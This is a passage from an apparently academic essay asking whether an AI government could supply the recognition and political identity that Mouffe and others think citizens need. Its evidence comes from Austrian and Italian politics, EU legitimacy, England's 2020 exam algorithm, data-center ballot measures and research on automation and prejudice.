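This would satisfy Hegel's condition if the miners accepted the system's standing. Its designers could also make it behave accordingly. In *Geist in the Machine*, Magee (2026) instructed an AI tutor to treat the learner as an autonomous subject, an idea taken from Hegel, and reports large improvements with three language models. But language models also played the learners and judged the results. The study is therefore evidence that a prompt can produce behaviour that looks like recognition, but it leaves open whether a person would feel recognized.

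The case against an AI government meeting these demands is that recognition has to be mutual. On the narrower and more common understanding, each party must grasp that the other is free and equal, and both must then accept limits on how they treat each other. Citizens could be answerable to an AI government for obeying its laws, but it is much less clear how the government would be answerable to citizens who could not remove it. Some philosophers use a wider notion, on which people can recognize an animal or a landscape by giving it proper regard. This expands only the range of things people can recognize, so it does not help show that a machine could recognize people.

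The experiments support part of this case and complicate another. Settlers and Hamas supporters responded to acknowledgment from people whose cause they rejected, so the other side can have standing to give recognition without being approved of or trusted. Its words probably carried weight because it was a party to the quarrel, had its own reasons to refuse, and would find the admission painful. Hamad wanted Israel to apologize for 1948, and an apology from the United Nations or a perfectly informed computer would not have met his demand.

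Much therefore depends on who did the wrong. If the AI government had ordered the closure itself, the miners could reasonably want it to acknowledge the harm, and its admission might satisfy some of them if a change in policy followed. But acknowledgment of the century of jokes about their accent would need to come from the people who had laughed.

### Leaving recognition to fellow citizens

An AI system could still help citizens to recognize each other. It could open the records of old mining accidents, work out what each region most needs to hear from the other, and propose concessions that would be about equally hard for both. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and the political scientist Robert Axelrod discuss historical cases, surveys and interviews with leaders, and suggest that negotiators can sometimes get past a sacred value by framing it differently. An AI system might do this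 well if it had enough information about both sides and kept trying for long enough.

An AI government could not make people in the port respect the miners by ordering them to. If it paid people to praise the miners, or penalized those who refused, the praise would satisfy the miners no more than the slave's praise satisfied Hegel's master. It might do better to remove obstacles to respect, such as schoolbooks that mock the valley, and then let people make up their own minds.

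Citizens would also need something to concede. If the port's elected council could block a new road to the valley but chose to support it as a gesture of respect, people in the valley would have reason to take the gesture seriously. If the AI government decided on every road, people in the port could offer only words. Words sometimes helped in the experiments, but participants imagined them coming from a state or a people with the power to refuse. For citizens to recognize each other, the government would therefore have to leave some decisions to them, including a few they might make badly.

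John Rawls and Habermas thought it was enough for people to have everyone's respect and the esteem of some, such as friends, family and fellow members of associations. The miners already get esteem from one another at the union hall and in the band, and people in protest movements often rely on each other for esteem when outsiders despise them. Opponents reply that strangers' insults still hurt, and that people want to appear in public without shame. If Rawls and Habermas are right, an AI government could leave esteem largely to such groups, provided it did not cut their funding.

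## Evidence from governments that offered results without identification

No country has let an AI government set policy to maximize welfare, so the closest test of the displacement claim comes from human governments that justified themselves by results and gave voters little real choice. If Mouffe is right, ethnic or moral hostility should have grown under these governments, and the lack of alternatives should explain that growth better than falling incomes do.

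### Austria's grand coalitions

Mouffe's main example is Austria. The Social Democrats and the conservative People's Party governed together in "grand coalitions" for much of the period after 1945, at first to avoid the conflicts that had dominated the interwar republic. Yamanaka reports that Mouffe thinks this stabilized the country but left little room for opposition, which gave Jörg Haider his chance. He became leader of the small Freedom Party in 1986 and turned it into a protest party against the coalition. He set an "us" of hard-working, patriotic Austrians against a "them" of governing parties, union officials, foreigners, and left-wing artists and intellectuals. His opponents called the party neo-Nazi and tried to exclude it, which in Mouffe's view let it pose as the victim of an elite.

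The party's results in national elections allow a rough check.

| Government | Freedom Party vote at the start | Freedom Party vote at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Grand coalition, until 1966 | 11.7% (predecessor party, 1949) | 5.4% (1966) |
| One-party governments, 1966–83 | 5.4% (1966) | 5.0% (1983) |
| Social Democrats and Freedom Party, 1983–86 | 5.0% (1983) | 9.7% (1986) |
| Grand coalition, 1987–2000 | 9.7% (1986) | 26.9% (1999) |
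| People's Party with the Freedom Party or Haider's later breakaway party, 2000–07 | 26.9% (1999) | 11.0% (2006) |
| Grand coalition, 2007–17 | 11.0% (2006) | 26.0% (2017) |
| People's Party and Freedom Party, 2017–19 | 26.0% (2017) | 16.2% (2019) |
| People's Party and Greens, from 2020 | 16.2% (2019) | 28.8% (2024) |

The two later grand coalitions fit the displacement claim well. The Freedom Party nearly tripled its vote under one and more than doubled it under the other. But the first grand coalition lasted two decades, and the nationalist vote, which was far smaller then, shrank during it. The party's vote also doubled in 1986, before the grand coalition returned, and its best result came after a government of conservatives and Greens, when voters had just lived through a pandemic and high inflation.

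One possible reason for the difference is that the older parties still gave people something to belong to. In the 1950s, Austrian Social Democrats and Catholics had their own sports clubs, youth groups and newspapers, even though their leaders governed together, and an unusually large share of adults belonged to a party. These separate camps were much weaker by the late 1980s. If this explanation is right, Austria better supports the version of Mouffe's claim in which people need to belong than the version in which they need an outlet for aggression.

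Others have explained Haider's rise differently. An article from the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung, a German left-wing foundation, points out that Austria's belated turn to neoliberal economic policy also began in the late 1980s. In *The spectre of Austria*, Adamson describes a widely held view that the Freedom Party's right-wing extremism was the main cause of its success. In a reply to Mouffe published by transversal, the Austrian philosopher Isolde Charim denied that neoliberalism had the unquestioned dominance in Austria that Mouffe saw in Britain. On her account, the Freedom Party offered more than an outlet for protest, since the new right-wing government's social policy was paternalistic and offered protection to people it counted as members of the national community.

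The party also lost support each time it governed with the People's Party. In *Why the left needs a political adversary not a moral enemy*, written a year after the party first entered government under Haider's influence, Mouffe (2001) expected the new coalition to last its full term. If it fell early, she thought, the most likely cause would be an internal split. The Freedom Party did split in 2002, and its vote fell to 10 percent. In 2003, Mouffe warned that such setbacks would not end the challenge from right-wing populists unless other parties offered people something to identify with. By 2008, openDemocracy reported, the Freedom Party had recovered to 17.5 percent, even though Haider had taken some of its voters to a rival party. *Two years on* (Carbonell, Schaumann and Kocsis, 2026) lists four optimistic accounts of far-right decline that have failed, including the hope that holding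 office damages far-right parties.

Austrians could put the opposition into office and see what it did, which citizens under an AI government could not do. The sharp falls in the Freedom Party's vote are therefore a poor guide to how discontent would develop under an AI government.

### The French National Front

Mouffe gives a similar explanation of the National Front in France. The Socialist president François Mitterrand came to power in 1981 with a programme of nationalization and turned to austerity in 1983. The National Front, led by Jean-Marie Le Pen, won 0.2 percent of the vote in the 1981 parliamentary election and 11 percent in the 1984 European election. Yamanaka reports Mouffe's view that Le Pen succeeded by presenting himself as the only challenger to the dominant consensus and speaking to the anger of people left behind by globalization.

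The timing fits, but unemployment was also rising, and people often use European elections to punish their government because so little depends on the result. In 1981 French voters also had about as clear a choice between left and right as any in western Europe, and if convergence caused the breakthrough, it did so within about a year.

In *Agonistic Representative Democracy in Europe*, Mouffe looks back on her prediction and puts most of the blame on social democrats who "abandoned the popular classes". She cites *Retour à Reims*, a memoir in which the sociologist Didier Eribon returns to his working-class family after thirty years and finds that they have gone from voting Communist to supporting the National Front. She also says that the left-wing party La France Insoumise won some of the Front's strongholds in 2017 because its members went there and talked to people. Her theory predicts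 this, since people who learned one political identity can learn another. But the political scientist Nonna Mayer, who studied the Front's electorate, found that many of its working-class voters had never been on the left, so Eribon's family may not be typical.

### Italy's governments of experts

Expert-led governments resemble rule by AI more closely than party coalitions do. In LSE EUROPP's *Five Minutes with Chantal Mouffe* (2013), Mouffe describes technocratic government as a real trend that would further undermine democracy. She objects to the idea that a bureaucracy might govern better without democratic constraints. The usual argument for AI government rests on the same idea.

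Italy has tried such governments more than once. The economist Mario Monti took office in November 2011 with a cabinet that contained no party politicians, and the main parties of left and right supported him. At the next election, in February 2013, the new Five Star Movement won over 25 percent of the vote by attacking the whole political establishment, while Monti's alliance won less than 11 percent. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, led another broad government in 2021 and 2022. The nationalist Brothers of Italy was the only large party to stay outside it, and its share of the vote rose from 4 percent in 2018 to 26 percent in 2022.

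Draghi was still popular when his government fell, which suggests that many Italians thought he governed well and still voted for the nationalist Brothers of Italy, his only serious opponents. An AI government could not assume that people who approved of its results would also be loyal to it. But the Brothers of Italy gained largely from two other right-wing parties, whose combined vote fell from 31 to 17 percent, so its success exaggerates how far the country as a whole moved. The Five Star Movement's voters did not turn mainly to ethnic hostility either, since the party campaigned against politicians and for a basic income. Monti had also raised taxes and cut pensions during a recession, and elected politicians who did the same usually lost too.

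### What happens when the main parties converge

Researchers have compared many elections to separate the effect of convergence from the circumstances of one country. Spoon and Klüver (2019), in *What explains mainstream party decline across Europe?*, used surveys covering more than 100,000 vote choices in 30 elections in 16 countries between 2001 and 2013. They measured convergence by how closely the main parties' election manifestos clustered on a left-right scale. The closer the parties were, the more likely their supporters were to switch to a party outside the mainstream. The relationship was statistically significant after controlling for differences between individuals, parties and party systems.

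Only 13 percent of the voters who left the mainstream chose nationalist parties. Another 36 percent chose communist parties, 26 percent greens, 14 percent agrarian parties and 8 percent Eurosceptic or special-issue parties. This supports Mouffe's view that people look for alternatives, but not her prediction that the alternatives will be ethnic or moral. She could answer that communist and green parties are the kind of democratic outlet she wants, so the danger arises only where voters can't find one. The data end in 2013, before several nationalist parties made their largest gains.

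Spoon and Klüver counted the voters whom the main parties lost but not those they won back. Cohen, Krause and Abou-Chadi, in *Comparative vote switching*, counted both, using 156 elections in 18 West European countries. For each election they estimated how many people moved between every pair of party types, or between voting and staying at home, and adjusted the survey answers to match the official results. They then examined how these movements changed as the positions of the largest centre-left and centre-right parties converged. Their measure of convergence runs from −4.14, where the two parties are furthest apart, to 0, where they hold the same position.

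For each one-unit step towards convergence, the main parties lost an extra 0.86 percent of the electorate to radical left, green or radical right parties (95 percent interval 0.19 to 1.55). They may also have gained an estimated 0.29 points more from those parties, though that interval includes zero. Cohen and colleagues put the probability that convergence caused a net loss at 87.5 percent, which is less certainty than researchers usually ask for.

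The effect of convergence looks small, but it could accumulate. When the main parties were closest together, Cohen and colleagues expected them to lose a net 2.27 percent of the electorate to challengers at an election. Four such elections in a row would bring the loss to about 9 percent. Convergence could therefore explain a fair part of a rise as large as Haider's in the 1990s, though the 9 percent would be spread over challengers of every kind.

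Two of the detailed results fit Mouffe's argument poorly. Convergence systematically increased the mainstream right's net losses to the radical right, but it did not explain the decline of the social democrats, whom she holds responsible. Mouffe also expects too much consensus to produce either apathy or hostility, but this study finds no sign that it produced apathy, since convergence had no systematic effect on how many of the main parties' voters stopped voting.

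An aggregative theorist like Downs would explain the flow of voters from the centre-right to the radical right without appealing to passions. A conservative whose party moves to the centre may switch because the radical right is now closer to his opinions. This explanation differs from the one based on passions over voters whose party stays just as close to their views while the rival party moves towards it. Downs's theory gives these voters no reason to leave, but they may still feel that their party no longer stands for anything.

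Grant and Tilley (2023), in *Why the left has more to lose from ideological convergence than the right*, tested this with surveys of 85,503 people at 71 elections in western Europe, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They compared people who were equally close to the nearest main party but disagreed about how far apart the main parties were. A one-standard-deviation increase in this perceived distance raised the odds of feeling attached to one of the parties by about 35 percent. A typical German voter in 2013 had about a one in three chance of feeling close to either major party if she thought the two were identical, and a two in three chance if she thought they were as far apart as possible. The relationship was about twice as strong for centre-left parties as for centre-right ones.

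This supports Mouffe's idea that people identify with a "we" more readily when it differs clearly from a "they". But people who already love a party tend to exaggerate how different it is from its rival, so the attachment may come first. Grant and Tilley therefore ran an experiment in Germany in 2019, giving different groups true information suggesting that the main parties' policies had become either more alike or more distinct. Among Social Democrats with little interest in politics, those who read about convergence felt about one point less attached to their party, on a scale from 0 to 3, than those who read about growing differences. Christian Democrats showed no significant effect.

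The experiment provides limited evidence. It included only 181 Social Democrats, split into five groups. Those who read only basic facts about the parties were about as weakly attached as those who read about policy convergence, so reading that the parties differed may have strengthened attachment more than reading about convergence weakened it. A group that read about convergence in both policies and coalitions showed no significant drop in attachment. Still, standing for something recognizable probably makes a party's supporters more loyal.

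Giving voters a policy they want may also fail to win them back. Mainstream parties have often adopted tougher positions on immigration to recover supporters from the radical right. Krause, Cohen and Abou-Chadi's analysis of 350 party strategies in 108 elections between 1976 and 2017 suggests that this does not work (Good Authority, *Embracing populism doesn't hurt right-wing parties. It may help them*). *When everyone talks about migration*, by Schwörer, Engler and Fernández-García, also describes mainstream parties that moved to the right and still lost. A preference-aggregating system might therefore enact the immigration policy that radical-right voters asked for and leave them as hostile as before. But voters may have doubted that the mainstream parties meant what they said, and an AI government could remove that doubt by enacting the policy.

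All these studies measure votes or attachment to parties, which are different from hostility towards a minority. In every election they cover, dissatisfied voters also had another party to vote for. The data don't cover governments without parties, so the estimates can't be used to predict how citizens would behave under an AI government that has none.

### The European Union and its lack of passion

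The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes input legitimacy, which a government has because its decisions reflect what the people want, from output legitimacy, which it has because its decisions solve their problems. The European Union has relied heavily on output legitimacy. Its citizens elect a parliament, and their national governments agree to most of its laws, but voters can't remove the officials who enforce its competition rules or the central bankers who set its interest rates. The EU justifies these arrangements mainly by saying they bring peace, trade and prosperity.

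Mouffe told LSE EUROPP that the EU was "a kind of bureaucratic, non-political environment" with no real debate about its direction. She said centrist national parties use the EU as an excuse, claiming they would like to follow different policies but Brussels won't allow it. People who want a different kind of European integration then get called anti-European, which she thinks strengthens the parties that want to end integration altogether.

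For several decades most citizens left European integration to their leaders, an attitude that political scientists called a "permissive consensus". Opposition grew as integration began to affect money, borders and citizenship. If people judged the EU mainly by its results, their support should have depended mostly on whether they or their country gained economically. Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks tested this in *Does Identity or Economic Rationality Drive Public Opinion on European Integration?* (2004) and found that identity was the stronger predictor. For example, people who thought of themselves only as French or British were much more sceptical of integration than those who also thought of themselves as European.

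Attachment to one's nation did not by itself make people oppose the EU, which agrees with Brewer's evidence that love of one's own group and hostility to others are separate. Hooghe and Marks's *Calculation, Community and Cues* (2005) also found that an exclusive national identity had a greater effect in countries where the political elite was divided over Europe. This is a problem for the displacement claim because it suggests that the feeling had less effect until somebody mobilized it. Mouffe could reply that the feeling was already there for a Haider or a Le Pen to use, and the later growth of Eurosceptic parties in many countries gives her some support.

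In *Passions of Identification* (2005), the Greek political theorist Yannis Stavrakakis, who works in the same tradition as Mouffe and Laclau, tries to explain why so few people feel passionate about being European. He argues that the builders of European identity concentrated on institutions and official symbols and neglected what the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan called *jouissance*, an intense enjoyment that binds people to an identity. National identity offers this enjoyment through festivals, food, football and the shared suspicion that foreigners want to take these pleasures away. The EU's opponents attracted the passion that it had failed to inspire. For years, British newspapers delighted their readers with stories, many of them false, about Brussels officials wanting to ban bent bananas or rename British sausages.

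Stavrakakis describes the contrast well, but Lacan's theory is hard to test, and people have sometimes been very passionate about Europe. In the winter of 2013–14, Ukrainians carried EU flags through months of protest in Kyiv, and about a hundred protesters died. In Britain, hundreds of thousands marched with the same flag after the country voted to leave. Sara Hobolt, Thomas Leeper and James Tilley found in *Divided by the Vote* (2021) that many Britons had come to identify as "Remainers" or "Leavers", which few had done before the referendum, and had strong feelings about the other side.

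People in both countries became intensely attached to Europe when an opponent threatened to take it away, as Mouffe would expect. But the British referendum was the kind of open contest between clear alternatives that she recommends, and it divided friends and families who had rarely argued about the EU before. A government that never held such a vote would avoid this division, but it would not know how deep the opposition went.

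The EU also differs from an AI government in several ways, some of which favor the AI government. The EU has no army or police force of its own to enforce its decisions, and a member state can leave. Its citizens can feel little about it because they can fight about most of what they care about in their national parliaments. An AI government that replaced those parliaments would lose this protection, although it would be much easier to hold responsible for what it did.

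### Whether EU money bought loyalty

Some of the British regions that received the most EU money voted to leave the EU in the June 2016 referendum. The EU gave its largest regional grants to areas where income per head was below 75 percent of the European average, which in Britain included Cornwall, west Wales and the Welsh valleys. In Cornwall, 56.5 percent of voters chose to leave, compared with 51.9 percent in the country as a whole. In Blaenau Gwent, a former coal and steel district in the valleys, 62 percent voted to leave.

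These figures alone prove little, because the EU funded these places because they were poor, and poor places were more likely to vote Leave anyway. In *Who Voted for Brexit?* (2017), Sascha Becker, Thiemo Fetzer and Dennis Novy compared 380 local authority areas. They found that an area's exposure to the EU, including through immigration, trade and regional funds, explained relatively little of its vote. Education, income, unemployment and a history of manufacturing explained much more.

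Riccardo Crescenzi, Marco Di Cataldo and Mara Giua came closer to isolating the effect of the funding in *It's Not about the Money* (2020). They compared places close to the boundary between regions that received the most generous funding and regions that did not. People on the two sides were otherwise fairly similar, so a sharp difference in the vote at the boundary would suggest that the funding had changed it. They found that the funding had no such effect on its own and reduced support for Leave only where the local job market had also improved.

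The boundary study suggests that in many places EU funding hadn't visibly changed people's lives, so they had no reason to be grateful for it. Where it had, they were somewhat more favourable to the EU. The referendum therefore may not prove, as is sometimes claimed, that people won't exchange their identity for money. This should encourage defenders of AI government, because a competent system would presumably spend regional funds on whatever improved people's prospects. But the studies concern a single vote, and a resident of Blaenau Gwent who noticed a new road may have credited the council or the Welsh government with it. People would reliably credit an AI government for its successes only if they held it responsible for everything else too, including what went wrong.

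### Economic explanations and polarized countries

Economic hardship explains part of what Mouffe attributes to the lack of alternatives. In *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019), Fetzer found that support for the anti-EU UK Independence Party rose most among the people and places that lost most from the welfare cuts that began in 2010. He concluded that Remain might have won without the cuts. *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (2018), by Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig, covered 15 West European countries and found that voters moved towards nationalist and radical-right parties in regions whose industries had faced more competition from Chinese imports. Kaye, in *Europe’s shrinking middle class is turning to the radical right*, describes a Viennese study of 13 countries in which voters who feared falling out of the middle class were more likely to support the radical right. The share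 of low-skilled workers who counted as middle class had dropped by 8.9 percentage points in about a decade.

These findings support the case for a welfare-optimizing AI government. If lost jobs and benefits cause much of the anger, a system that protected people's incomes would remove much of the reason for it. The import studies are especially useful because they compare regions of the same country. Everyone in a country chooses among the same national parties, so a lack of choice between those parties can't by itself explain why one region shifted further politically than another.

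Mouffe blames Brexit largely on Tony Blair, whose programme, she says, benefited the middle classes of southern England while industrial regions in the north were left to decline. On this view, hardship causes discontent, and the available parties determine whether people direct it at employers or at immigrants. This is plausible and fits most of the evidence, but it weakens the displacement claim, because a government that prevented the hardship might have much less passion to deal with, even if it offered no alternatives.

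Nationalists have also won in countries where voters had a clear choice. The Republican and Democratic parties in the United States had been moving apart for decades when Donald Trump won in 2016. Yamanaka reports that Mouffe sees Trump's supporters as white working-class and middle-class people abandoned by neoliberalism. Mouffe could add that both parties had long supported free trade, so voters had no choice on the issue that hurt them most. That may be true, but every country has some such issue, and if Mouffe's defenders can always point to one after an election, her theory explains less than it seems to.

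In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party and the Socialists had been bitter rivals for years when he won a two-thirds majority in 2010. He governed as a nationalist until the centre-right leader Péter Magyar defeated him in a landslide in April 2026. Brookings' *Europe's fractured politics and what they reveal about democracy* (2026) calls that election the most important in Europe so far that year. Mouffe says that right-wing populism has different causes in eastern Europe, so Hungary is not direct evidence against her view. The two countries are still evidence against the hope that clear alternatives would be enough to prevent hostility. They do not refute the claim that a lack of alternatives breeds hostility, since it can have several causes.

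### Governments that keep support through performance

Some governments seem to win acceptance mainly by doing their job well. *Coalition governments reduce partisan animosity*, an article in The Loop, reports that voters dislike another party less when it governs with their own, but only if they think the government is performing well. This complicates Mouffe's criticism of grand coalitions, because a successful one may reduce hostility between the parties' supporters even as it pushes others towards a protest party. The direction of cause is uncertain, though, because voters who already like the other party may judge the joint government more kindly.

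In early 2025, 74 percent of EU citizens told the Eurobarometer, the EU's official survey, that their country had benefited from membership, the highest figure since pollsters first asked the question in 1983. Many of these people vote for Eurosceptic parties or feel little for the EU, but they don't want to leave it. An AI government may need only this kind of acceptance, much as most people feel no passion for their water company but don't rebel against it.

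Singapore is the usual example of a state that governs by results. The People's Action Party has ruled since 1959, and in that time the country has gone from poverty to great wealth. The party won 65.6 percent of the vote in 2025. Voters could have chosen another party, but the government has hindered its opponents with lawsuits and tight control of the press, so the figure probably overstates the party's popularity. The government has also never relied on results alone. It built a national identity through schools, military service and an annual parade, and it limits how many flats in each public housing block may go to each ethnic group, so that Chinese, Malay and Indian families live side by side.

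China's rulers also point to decades of rising incomes. Edward Cunningham, Tony Saich and Jesse Turiel found in *Understanding CCP Resilience* (2020) that 93 percent of Chinese respondents were satisfied with the central government in 2016. Because people in an authoritarian state may be afraid to say otherwise, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) asked respondents only how many statements on a list they agreed with, which concealed their opinion of each one. Support for the Communist Party was over 90 percent when people were asked directly, but between 50 and 70 percent by this method. That is still a majority, but rising incomes may not be the only reason for it, because the party has also spent more than thirty years teaching patriotism in schools and reminding citizens of what foreign powers once did to China.

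Both governments offer their people something to identify with as well as prosperity, so neither shows what would happen with prosperity alone. An AI government that maximized welfare but did not address identity would rely on less than either of them does.

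## Whether political passions would turn against an AI government

Citizens might accept an AI government without feeling much about it. If they did feel strongly, they could turn against the system, turn against other people, such as immigrants or residents of a rival region, unite as human beings against a machine, or grow attached to the system and defend it. All four reactions could happen in one country at the same time. The evidence comes from smaller cases, including an exam formula, votes on data centers, industrial robots and a chatbot.

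### Hostility to the system: England's exam algorithm

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid, including the A-levels that pupils in England take at about 18 and that decide university places. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate each student's grade in each subject and rank the students. The estimates were generous and would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7 to 13.9 percent in one year, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). The education secretary wanted results to follow the pattern of earlier years, so Ofqual calculated most grades with a formula instead.

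For each subject at each school, the formula started from the grades of earlier students there, usually over three years. It adjusted them for how well the new students had done in their exams at 16, then assigned the resulting grades in order of rank. The Economics Observatory illustrates this with a class of 20 in which the top 1 percent can get an A*, the top 25 percent at least an A, the top 45 percent at least a B and the top 65 percent at least a C. A student's position is her rank minus a half, divided by the size of the class. The tenth student is at 9.5/20, or 47.5 percent, so she gets a C. The top student is at 2.5 percent, so she can't get an A* however good she is. The bottom two fail because earlier students at the school failed.

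The formula did not work for very small classes, so Ofqual used the teachers' estimates for those and combined the estimates with the formula's results for slightly larger classes. Private schools tend to have small classes, and their share of top grades rose the most. Overall, the formula lowered 39.1 percent of the teachers' grades and raised 2.2 percent.

Students received these grades on August 13. Thousands of people complained online and marched in the streets. The magazine Dazed reported that their slogan was "Fuck the algorithm". On August 14, Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old from a London comprehensive school, threatened legal action, according to *Government announces u-turn over A-level grading* (2020) by his lawyers, Leigh Day. The government gave in on August 17. BBC News' *A-levels and GCSEs* reported that students would get their teachers' estimates unless the formula had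 given them a higher grade.

Ofqual had a reasonable defence. Its formula put 96.4 percent of grades within one grade of the teacher's estimate, and Ofqual found no evidence of bias against any group. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* reviewed the models used in all four parts of the UK and noted that the regulators' own analyses had found no widening of the gaps between groups. But the public did not have confidence in any of the four models, and the review identified the belief that poorer students had lost out as a key cause of the anger. A student can also lose a university place over a difference of one grade, even though that difference looks small in an average.

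The protest fits Mouffe's account of how a "we" forms. The formula judged students partly by their schools' past results, so teenagers who had never met learned that they had lost for the same reason, and that private schools had gained. The protest also fits Canetti's view that people accept defeat in a contest they took part in. Exams are unfair too, since a student may have a bad day or get the wrong questions. But the Economics Observatory suggests that students would have seen a bad exam result as their own responsibility, whereas they had no control over the formula. At a House of Commons hearing, the committee's chair similarly summarized Ofqual's position as the view that people would not accept grades for exams nobody had sat.

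Self-interest also explains much of the protest. The new policy kept every grade that the formula had raised, and the campaign against the algorithm did not insist on reversing those increases. Many students probably objected more to getting lower grades than to having a formula set them.

The students could also pressure their government, which gave in after four days. An AI government might give in too, since a maximizer would count the students' distress and could recalculate. But if it gave in whenever people marched, every group would have a reason to march. If it refused, the students would have nobody to appeal to and could not punish it in an election.

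### Anger at AI companies

On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local ballot measures about data centers, the large computing facilities that run AI systems. Voters favoured limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*). They approved five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month pauses, among other limits, and rejected 13 measures that would have allowed or endorsed development. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

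Such votes usually take place where a project has already upset people, so the result of 40 out of 41 overstates opposition in the country as a whole. Opposition is still widespread, however. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) describes a national poll in which about two thirds of respondents opposed building new data centers and 57 percent thought AI was bad for society.

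The voters' reasons were mostly ordinary ones, so these votes are weak evidence that people reject AI, or of how they would treat an AI government. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions electricity bills, land use and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution. People might oppose a steelworks for the same reasons.

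Other complaints are about who owns AI and who profits from it. In Britain, three in five people told YouGov that they were not fans of the big AI companies (Hale, 2026, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*). A majority of Americans would make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund (Landymore, 2026, *A Majority of Americans Now Support Seizing Wealth From AI Industry*). People who want this presumably expect AI to be worth owning. An AI government that belonged to the public and paid for its own electricity could satisfy them, but people could still object that a machine should not choose policy.

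People can also enjoy AI products but reject AI rule. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72 percent of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 percent in November 2024, but Americans still preferred humans to make consequential decisions. A person's opinion of AI companies or their products therefore doesn't determine whether that person would accept AI rule. The two attitudes would be harder to separate if one of these companies built the governing system, because critics could say that the company ruled the country.

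The data-center voters also had a legitimate way to win, by campaigning and voting, and the developers who lost can come back with a better offer. This is close to what Mouffe wants from a democracy, so we can infer little from the votes about what the same people would do without a democracy.

### Hostility towards other people

People who lose out to machines often direct their votes against other people. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They could not rely on people's current jobs, because a factory worker replaced by a robot might since have become a van driver. Instead, they estimated which jobs each person would probably have had before robots spread, and combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs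 and how fast the country was installing robots.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a man of a certain age and education would once have had a 40 percent chance of working in a factory and a 60 percent chance of working in a shop. If the automation scores for those jobs are 0.9 and 0.3, his score is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54. A woman with a 10 percent chance of factory work and a 90 percent chance of shop work scores 0.36. The difference between their scores matters more the faster their country adopts robots. The method can therefore give two neighbours different scores, which a comparison of whole regions can't.

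People more exposed to robots were more likely to support the radical right, even after Anelli and colleagues controlled for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, cultural traditionalism and globalization. In an earlier working paper, Anelli and his co-authors found that more exposed people were also less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics. Radical-right parties in these years campaigned mainly against immigration and hardly at all against robots.

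This seems to fit the displacement claim. Stanig, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the reaction may have taken a right-wing form partly because unions had declined. That explanation fits Mouffe's view, since a strong union would have offered the same worker another "we" and a different opponent, his employer. But Stanig only suspected that the decline of unions played a role, and the team was still collecting the data to test it.

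People can vote for a party without being hostile to a group, so the psychologists Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz measured attitudes directly. Their *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (2020) reports 12 studies with more than 31,000 people. Seven used older surveys from the United States and Europe, and found that people who worried more about automation also had more negative attitudes towards immigrants. The later studies linked this to two perceived threats, one to jobs and resources and one to values and ways of life. In two experiments about layoffs, automation also led participants to discriminate more against immigrants.

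A defender of AI government can point out that robots create wealth even as they displace workers. Colantone told Bocconi University that firms that adopt robots tend to succeed, producing resources that could pay for redistribution. A welfare-optimizing AI government could tax these gains to protect people who lost their jobs, probably more consistently than most elected governments have. That would address the threat to people's incomes but might not address the threat to their way of life. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports an Elon University poll in which 64 percent of Americans agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks.

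Robots also do not allocate hospitals, as a government does. If an AI government moved a hospital from the mining valley to the port, the miners could blame the system, the port, or both. The students of 2020 attacked the algorithm and also resented the private schools. If the miners could not hurt or remove the system, they might find it easier to take their anger out on the port. They could do this without violence, for instance by refusing to hire people from there. This is speculation, but it fits the experiments in which rivals showed hostility mainly by withholding benefits.

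### A common human "we"

There is also evidence that thinking about robots makes people less prejudiced. Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray reported six studies with 3,312 participants in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (2020). People who were more anxious about robot workers were less anxious about other human groups. Drawing participants' attention to the growing robot workforce made them less prejudiced and more willing to accept members of other groups as leaders or relatives. In an economic simulation, they also paid members of different groups more equally. The researchers attributed this to "panhumanism", a sense that all human beings belong together.

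This seems to contradict Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, possibly because the two teams made people think about automation differently. When a company is about to lay people off, every human worker is a rival for the remaining jobs, whereas thinking of robots as a different sort of worker makes the differences between humans look smaller. An experiment could test this by separately varying the number of jobs at stake and the prominence of the robots.

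If the explanation is right, an AI government that divided benefits between regions would keep them competing for its favour, while one that took the same powers away from everyone might bring the regions together. Freud suggested that hatred of an institution can unite people just as love can. A maximizer meant to reduce prejudice would then have a reason to make itself slightly unpopular with everyone.

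If all humans united against a machine, their "we" would include everybody, which Mouffe thinks no political "we" can do. This would support Abizadeh's argument that a group needs a contrast but not necessarily human outsiders. But an AI government would have human supporters. Some would have built it, some would live in towns that did well under it, and some would just prefer it to politicians. People who saw themselves as defending humanity could easily come to see these supporters as traitors, which would bring back antagonism between citizens.

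The effects Jackson and his colleagues found were also reactions to brief reminders, and nobody knows whether they would last for years under a real government. Brewer's work gives another reason for doubt, because a group of eight billion people will struggle to compete with a union or a church if small, distinctive groups attract the strongest loyalty.

### Attachment to the AI

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had been talking to, with GPT-5. Many users were upset, and some wrote about the old model as a friend they had lost. They organized under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI gave paying customers access to the old model again. When the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. Because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, that still meant several hundred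 thousand people.

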